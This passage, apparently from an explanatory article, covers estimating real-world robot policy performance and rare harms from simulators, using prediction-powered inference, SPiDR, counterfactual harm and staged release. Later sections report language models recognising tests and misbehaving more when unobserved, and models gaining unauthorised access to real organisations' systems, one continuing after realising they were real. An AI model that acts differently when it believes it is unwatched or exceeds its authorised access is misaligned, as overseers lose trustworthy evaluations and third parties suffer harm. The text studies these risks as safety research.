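On this task, the simulator had a correlation of 0.915 and an MMRV of zero when all the policies had learned from real data. For the four policies in the table, the correlation is −0.35 and the MMRV is 0.42. More widely, in five of the six comparisons between simulated and real training data, the version trained on simulated data did better in the simulator but worse in reality. In the sixth, the two versions tied in the simulator.

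Before releasing a simulator-trained policy, a developer needs to test the same simulator-trained policies in simulation and in reality, and compare the results. Policies with near-perfect simulated scores can still perform poorly, and very differently from one another, in reality. In a bin task with a two-armed robot, four simulator-trained policies succeeded in 97% or 98% of simulated runs, but their real success rates were 0%, 9%, 28% and 45%.

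### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

If simulated success rates are wrong, a developer can use paired trials to estimate the error and subtract it. Statisticians call the general method prediction-powered inference, which combines many predictions, here simulated runs, with a few reliable measurements.

Suppose that a developer draws *N* starting situations and runs the policy on them in simulation only, with results $f_j$. The developer then draws *n* more from the same distribution and runs the policy on each in both places, with simulated result $f_i$ and real result $y_i$. A success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The corrected estimate of the real success rate is

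$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-f_i).$$

On average, the first term equals the simulated success rate, and the second equals the real rate minus the simulated rate. Adding them cancels the simulated rate and leaves the real rate, however wrong the simulator is.

The two sets of runs are independent, so their variances add:

$$\text{standard error}=\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{N}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(y-f)}{n}}.$$

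For example, suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 10,000 simulated runs. In 50 paired trials, it succeeds 39 times in simulation and 31 times in reality, and the two results disagree in 10 trials. The counts must then be:

| | Real success | Real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated success | 30 | 9 |
| Simulated failure | 1 | 10 |

The average difference is (1 − 9)/50 = −0.16, so the corrected estimate is 80% − 16% = 64%. The real trials alone give 62%. The corrected estimate is higher because the simulator scored 78% on the 50 paired situations and 80% on the larger set, which suggests that the paired situations were slightly harder than average.

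The variance of the differences is 10/50 − 0.16² = 0.1744. The standard error is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{10{,}000}+\frac{0.1744}{50}}\approx0.059,$$

or 5.9 percentage points. With the real trials alone, it would be $\sqrt{0.62\times0.38/50}$, or 6.9 points. The developer would need about 67 real trials to match the corrected estimate, so the simulator has saved about 17, or a quarter.

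The standard error would still round to 5.9 points with a million simulated runs instead of 10,000, because nearly all of it comes from the 50 paired trials.

The saving also depends on whether the simulator fails in the same situations as the real robot. Suppose the totals of 39 and 31 stayed the same but the results disagreed in 20 trials instead of 10. The estimate would still be 64%, but its standard error would be 8.7 points, and the developer would do better to ignore the simulator. When *N* is large, the method helps only if $y-f$ varies less than *y* does. If real and simulated results vary equally, the correlation between them across individual trials has to be above 0.5. This differs from the correlation across policies, because a simulator can rank policies well without predicting which trials will fail.

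In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) used this method to test robot arms that pick up objects and put them down. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, made a 3D model of each from a photograph, and scored partial successes as well as complete ones. Each evaluation used 60 paired tests and hundreds or thousands of extra simulated ones.

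For a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate, the correlation between paired results was 0.72, and the method saved over 25% of the real trials. For a more general policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the method saved over 20%. When the same general policy was tested without one difficult starting position, the correlation was about −0.05 and the simulator saved no real trials. The simulator could predict that this position was harder than the others, but little about which objects the robot would drop. So the savings depend on the mix of situations tested as well as on the simulator.

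To make the pairs comparable, Badithela and colleagues used the same random seed for the real and simulated runs, and averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions around each real start. They used confidence intervals that hold for any number of trials instead of the approximate standard errors in the example above, which can be unreliable in small samples. A related method that adjusts how heavily it relies on the simulator gave narrow intervals, but in a test where they knew the true answer, its intervals missed it more often as they added simulated runs.

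Their guarantee requires the paired and extra situations to come from the same distribution, which was only approximately true in their robot experiments. The extra simulated objects came from a separate online collection, filtered to resemble the real ones. If the extra objects were easier and raised the simulated success rate by 5 points, the corrected estimate would also be 5 points too high. More paired trials with the original objects wouldn't remove that error.

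*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same kind of estimator for fine robotic manipulation, with simulated scenes reconstructed from real ones. The method needs each simulated trial to correspond to a real one. It would not directly suit the *SimFoundry* results, because those researchers deliberately matched the range of starting positions in simulation and reality, not the individual positions.

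### Harms too rare to observe

A standard error of 6 points may be good enough for choosing a policy to stack dishes, but it is far too large to check whether a harm happens less than once in 10,000 runs. The developer will probably see no such harm in 50 real trials, whether or not the policy is safe enough.

If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in *n* trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

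$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the failure rate were any higher, the developer would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

| Real trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Even the perfect real-world scores in the dish-stacking task are compatible with a true failure rate of one in nine, if each score came from 25 independent runs. The limit also assumes that the trials resemble actual use. Three hundred runs in one laboratory are little evidence of how the policy would perform in a room with a dog. If the developer changes the policy after the trials, then strictly speaking the earlier runs no longer count.

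Simulated runs look like a way around this limit, since a computer can do a million of them overnight. But any real harm happens either in a situation where the simulator would also show harm or in one where it wouldn't, so

$$P(\text{real harm})\le P(\text{simulated harm})+P(\text{real harm but no simulated harm}).$$

Suppose a million simulated runs and 300 paired trials produce no harm. The simulated runs limit the first term to about 3 in a million. Only the paired trials provide evidence about the second term, and they limit it to about 1 in 100. A billion simulated runs would lower the limit on the first term but leave the limit on the second at about 1 in 100.

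Prediction-powered inference has the same limit, although its usual formula can hide it. In this example all 300 differences are zero, so the estimated harm rate is zero with a standard error of zero. The formula fails here because it estimates variation from disagreements, and the sample contains none. A harm that happens once in 1,000 real runs and never in the simulator would produce this result about 74% of the time.

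To claim more, the developer needs evidence that the simulator represents the causes of the harm. Suppose road records show that a pedestrian steps in front of a car on one trip in 10,000. In 300 staged tests on a track, the car always stops for a dummy, which puts an upper bound of about 1% on its failure rate in that situation. Multiplying the two rates gives an upper bound of about one such crash per million trips. Showing the same thing through ordinary driving would take 3 million trips without such a crash. If the simulator also reproduces the stopping distances measured on the track, it can help extend the result to speeds and angles that the track tests did not cover.

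The argument works only if the dummies appear as suddenly as real pedestrians do, and it covers only one kind of crash. Badithela and colleagues make a similar point about earlier driving research that simulated dangerous situations more often than they occur and then corrected for the difference. Its safety guarantees can be biased, because it is hard to model how often each situation occurs.

If a real failure happens, the developer can also test the simulator by running it thousands of times from the same conditions. If no simulated run fails, the simulator probably lacks the cause of the failure, and its millions of earlier safe runs are almost no evidence about that harm.

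## What harm can the gap cause, and what limits it?

A simulator can predict nearly everything correctly and still lead to serious harm because it leaves out one hazard. Suppose a policy makes decisions worth about 1 each, and a shortcut adds 0.005 to each of them. Once in 10,000 decisions, the shortcut also causes an accident that costs 100. Its true effect on the average decision is

$$0.005-\frac{100}{10{,}000}=-0.005.$$

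If the simulator leaves out the accident, the shortcut appears to be worth +0.005 and the policy learns to take it. Over a million decisions, the policy gains 5,000 from the shortcut and causes about 100 accidents, which lose it 10,000.

Ordinary checks would probably miss this. The simulated average of 1.005 is within about 1% of the true average of 0.995. A live trial of 1,000 decisions has a 90% chance of containing no accident, and the real gain would then match the simulated one. By the 3/*n* rule, ruling out a rate this high would take about 30,000 decisions without an accident. Giving accidents a larger penalty in the simulator wouldn't help either, because the simulator never produces one.

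Safety can also fail when the simulator includes the hazard but slightly underestimates it. Designers often give each unsafe event a harm score and require the policy to keep its expected total score below a limit. Riskier policies often get more reward, so training tends to find a policy right at the limit in simulation. If the simulator underestimates the total even slightly, the policy exceeds the limit in the real world, even if its reward barely changes.

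*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where this happens however small the simulator's error is. In it, a policy chooses between two actions, either of which may lead to a state that is both rewarding and unsafe. The probability of reaching that state must not exceed 51%.

| Action | Probability in simulation | Probability in reality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 51% | 52% |
| B | 50% | 51% |

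Training selects A, because it earns more and meets the limit in simulation. In reality, only B meets the limit. Domain randomisation doesn't help in this example, because all the simulators give the same probabilities.

### Tightening the limit where simulators disagree

SPiDR makes training more cautious in situations where the simulator is likely to be wrong. It starts from ordinary domain randomisation. At each step, it also gives the current state and action to a further group of simulators and measures how much their predictions of the next state differ. If $c(s,a)$ is the original safety cost and $v(s,a)$ is the variance of these predictions, summed over the parts of the state, the new cost is

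$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a).$$

The reward and the limit stay the same, so the policy has less room for risky actions where the simulators disagree.

For example, suppose three simulated cars take the same bend. At high speed they finish 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 metres from a wall, and at low speed they finish 1.18, 1.20 and 1.22 metres from it. The variance is about 0.027 at high speed and 0.00027 at low speed. With $\lambda = 10$, the penalties are about 0.27 and 0.003. If the original cost is 0.1 at either speed and the limit is 0.2, only the slow turn is acceptable once the penalty is added.

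As and colleagues prove that a policy's real cost is at most its simulated cost plus a term proportional to the distance between the simulated and real dynamics. If the penalty is at least as large as that term, a policy whose simulated cost plus penalty stays within the limit will also stay within it in reality. Nobody can calculate the distance without real data, so SPiDR uses disagreement between simulators instead.

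This substitution requires reality to be close to the mixture of simulators and the simulators to always disagree by some minimum amount. The designer must also choose a large enough $\lambda$, and some policy must be able to meet the tightened limit. These assumptions exclude the accident in the opening example. The proof measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if something that can happen in reality is impossible in every simulator. If all the simulators leave out the same accident, the omission also creates no disagreement between them.

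As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and on the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The car's safety cost penalized hitting obstacles and leaving the permitted area. The Go1's safety cost was 1 for each time step in which any joint was in the outermost quarter of its range, where the legs could hit each other. They ran each policy in five real trials on the car or ten on the Go1.

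SPiDR's policies stayed within the safety limit on both robots. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation stayed within it in simulation but greatly exceeded it in reality. On the Go1, reward fell by a similar amount for both methods when the policies moved to the real robot, so comparing rewards would not have revealed the difference in safety. On the car, SPiDR also did better at the task, because its slower policies overshot the target less often.

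A simpler remedy is to reduce the safety limit in simulation by the same amount everywhere. As and colleagues tried this on the car, but even a simulated limit of zero didn't produce a safe policy. It was hard to find a policy in training that met such a strict limit. A uniform reduction also makes the policy cautious even in states that the simulator predicts well.

With five or ten trials per policy, these results are evidence only about frequent problems, such as joints moving too far. The researchers also used the real robots to tune $\lambda$, so the tests were not entirely independent of real data. They argue that even the first deployment is safe if the designer starts with a large enough $\lambda$, but choosing that value requires some idea of how accurate the simulator is.

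### Comparing harm with a default policy

A safety penalty can also apply to failures that no policy could avoid. If a simulated run starts with a car sliding towards a wall, the car may hit it under every policy. Penalising that collision can destabilise training, because the penalty keeps growing without making the collision avoidable. Designers can start every run in a safe state instead, but then the policy may get little practice near the limits of safety.

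*Do No Harm* (Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker, 2024) addresses this by penalising a policy only for damage beyond what a default policy would have caused. In the paper's experiments, the default policy braked as hard as possible, with simple steering. At each state the policy visits, the simulator replays the next few steps under the default, with the same random events. A learned estimate covers what would happen after that.

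Let $G_\pi$ be the severity of the worst safety violation under the policy and $G_0$ the severity under the default. A negative value means that no violation occurs. In simplified form, the harm is

$$H=\max\big(0,\;G_\pi-\max(0,G_0)\big).$$

| Result under the policy | Result under the default | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Collision of severity 5 | Collision of severity 5 | 0 |
| Collision of severity 5 | Collision of severity 2 | 3 |
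| Collision of severity 5 | No collision | 5 |
| No collision | No collision, with more room to spare | 0 |

Training then looks for the policy with the highest reward that causes no harm in this sense.

The comparison uses the same random events because averages can hide harm, as in the earlier example of two treatments with equal recovery rates. If the policy crashes only on wet roads, and the default crashes equally often but only on dry roads, the default would have avoided every crash that happens under the policy.

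This definition depends heavily on the simulator. Vaskov and colleagues assume that they can rerun the simulation with the same random events, which is impossible on a real road. If the simulator leaves out a hazard, neither policy encounters it, and the calculated harm is zero. If the simulator understates the strength of the brakes, it may show that braking would have led to the same collision, and the definition would not count a crash that the policy could have avoided as harm. A poor default policy similarly lowers the standard for comparison.

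Vaskov and colleagues tested two versions of their method, one that limited the severity of harm and one that limited its probability, only in simulation. When a rover drove through a corridor with uncertain friction, the version that limited probability caused harm in 2% of 20,000 runs, compared with 4% to 10% for methods without a counterfactual comparison. On a harder task, parking a lorry with a trailer, the version that limited severity did best, causing harm in 11% of runs, compared with 16% to 23% for the methods without a counterfactual comparison.

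The improvement is useful, but 11% is far from the goal of zero harm. A different version did best on each task, so a designer would have to choose one before knowing which was safer in the real system. The extra simulation increased training time by 5% for the rover and 25% for the lorry.

### Fallback controllers and staged release

Safeguards can also act after training. A fallback controller is a second policy that takes over when the main one proposes an action that could make an accident unavoidable. Vaskov and colleagues describe this approach, often called shielding, but didn't test it. For training in simulation, they prefer penalties to a shield because a shield limits what the policy can try, and simulated crashes do no damage.

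Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop. The policy's next action would keep the car at the same speed for half a second, taking it 5 metres closer to an obstacle. If the obstacle is at least 15 metres away, the controller can allow this because the car will still have room to stop. Otherwise, the controller brakes immediately.

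This check also relies on a model. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 12.5 metres to stop. A controller designed for dry roads could start braking only 10 metres from the obstacle, and the car would then hit it at about 4.5 metres per second. A designer can always assume wet roads, but then the car has to start braking 17.5 metres away even when the road is dry. A fallback controller is most reliable when it depends on a simple, measurable limit, such as a maximum insulin dose.

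A staged release limits the damage from hazards nobody foresaw. The operator lets the policy make a small share of decisions, watches for harm, and expands that share only if the results are acceptable. The operator should set the stopping rule in advance, because it is tempting to explain away an accident once the release is under way.

In the opening example, a first stage of 1,000 decisions would probably not reveal the hazard, but its small size limits the expected number of accidents to 0.1. If the operator withdraws the policy immediately after its first accident, there will be at most one accident, instead of about 100 in a million decisions. If the policy makes another 20,000 decisions before the operator learns of the accident, about two more will happen.

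Withdrawing the new policy after its first accident would be too strict if the old policy also causes accidents. If the old policy causes an accident once in 5,000 decisions and the new one once in 10,000, the operator would be withdrawing the safer policy. The operator should compare the two accident rates instead, but this takes more data and allows more accidents before the operator can choose between the policies.

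In another kind of staged release, described by As and colleagues, the policy becomes less cautious over time. They start with the largest $\lambda$ on the real robot and reduce it until the measured safety cost is close to the limit. This works for joint movements, which sensors can record at every step, but not for rare accidents.

All of these safeguards can reduce performance. If its simulators' predictions differ, SPiDR may avoid a profitable action that is safe in reality, although As and colleagues found only a limited loss in their tests. In the opening example, limiting the shortcut to 1% of the first million decisions would lose 4,950 in rewards if the accident turned out to be impossible. If the accident is possible with probability *q*, the shortcut's expected value is $0.005-0.01q$ per decision. On these figures alone, using the shortcut is the better choice if *q* is below 50%,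 but a staged release can reveal the hazard before it causes many accidents.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may also recognise a simulation and behave differently in it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 2% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90% of simulated cases but only 1% of real ones, it will misbehave in 0.29% of simulated cases and 1.98% of real ones. The simulation would understate the misbehaviour rate by a factor of about seven.

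Recent models can often recognise tests when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts from tests and real use, and asked which came from tests. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript from real use. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5, and the newest model in each closed-source family did best.

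Some tests are harder to recognise. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, checked whether models could distinguish its staff's real use of a coding assistant from ordinary coding tasks run in its test software. All the models performed close to chance (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). This suggests that the models couldn't recognise a test from the software alone, but the comparison left out the institute's scenarios about sabotaging safety research, which might look more suspicious.

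Recognising a test when asked is also different from thinking about it unprompted. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 1.20% to 26.80% of samples from two groups of such tests, but in only 0.018% of real traffic. When the researchers simulated ordinary use, the rates on three measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, so this approach seems to reduce the problem substantially. These figures miss cases in which the model recognised a test without mentioning it.

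The effect on behaviour is less clear. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 openly available models 200 harmful requests with different introductions. Without an introduction, the models complied with 18.0% of the requests on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the models were told a grader would assess the answer, which suggests that tests can make models look safer than they are. But it fell further, to 12.2%, when they were told the situation was real. Calling the situation hypothetical barely changed the average, though it raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one model.

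A model that suspects a test may behave better because someone is judging it, or worse because the consequences seem imaginary. Nayan and colleagues also found that a model's ability to recognise tests was mostly a poor predictor of its behaviour. They studied fairly small models and told them the situation directly, so the effects may differ in size in larger models that work it out for themselves.

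For larger models, the evidence comes mostly from their developers. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post in the newsletter thezvi, cites an experiment in which Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test. This modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, including cooperation with misuse, and had little effect on other results. The tests may therefore have made the model look somewhat safer than it was. Alternatively, the same signals may help the model recognise misuse in real conversations, in which case suppressing them would make it less safe than it is in normal use. For the later Opus 4.8, Anthropic again reported "only modest behavioral effects" from signs of test awareness, but considered the trend worth watching.

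Testers can try to make simulations more realistic. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan et al., 2026) describes a simulator that drafts several actions, uses feedback from a copy of the tested model to make them more realistic, and continues with the most convincing one. The researchers also ran the model inside software like that used by real coding agents. Both techniques made tests harder to distinguish from real use. However, relying on the model's own feedback could leave clues that the model detects but doesn't report.

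### Mistaking real systems for simulated ones

The opposite mistake, taking real systems for simulated ones, can harm people directly. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The instructions described the setting as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. For at least part of each of the six runs, the models believed the real systems belonged to the exercise.

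The three models involved responded differently to signs that the systems were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but decided that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, although Anthropic says that it still went further than it should have. The company sees a possible improvement in newer models, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

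*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which followed a security incident at AISI in July 2026, reports simulated tests of several models. Most of the models raised the possibility, in more than half of their samples, that internet services were simulated. The report notes that if this belief affected their behaviour, the tests could overestimate how often they would misbehave in real use.

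A model that treats a real system as simulated can damage it, while the opposite mistake may only cause the model to fail a task. Suppose an action is worth 1 in a simulation but causes damage of 100 in a real system. Even a model that assigns a 95% probability to being in a simulation should not take the action, because its expected value is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05.

Making tests more realistic could increase this danger. Anthropic points out that cybersecurity tests often contain realistic details, so such details aren't clear evidence that a target is real. A model that has seen many convincing simulations may have more trouble telling real targets from simulated ones. Testers therefore need to keep simulations separate from real systems without relying on the model to notice a mistake. Anthropic's proposed measures include checking internet access before a test, monitoring runs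 as they happen, and telling the model clearly which systems it may attack.

### The risks of learning live

A policy that learns by trial and error in the real system can hurt people, which is a main reason for using simulators. Training in simulation is therefore not necessarily more dangerous, even though the simulator may omit a hazard.

Suppose a live learner needs 100,000 decisions to become competent and causes an accident in 1% of them, for a total of 1,000 accidents. The simulator-trained policy in the opening example causes one accident per 10,000 decisions, so it would take 10 million decisions to cause as many. If the live learner causes no accidents once trained, live learning is safer in the long run, but only if the operator never corrects the simulator-trained policy. With monitoring and a staged release, the operator could withdraw that policy after a few accidents.

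Live learning can also miss a rare hazard. In 100,000 decisions, a learner that always took the shortcut would have only about ten accidents from it, and might not connect them with the shortcut. But people usually watch a system closely while it is learning. They may watch a finished policy less closely, and its mistakes can spread quickly if a company releases it everywhere at once.

Keeping the current policy has risks too. If human operators cause two accidents per 10,000 decisions, switching to the flawed simulator-trained policy would halve the number of accidents, even though the simulator wrongly predicted none.
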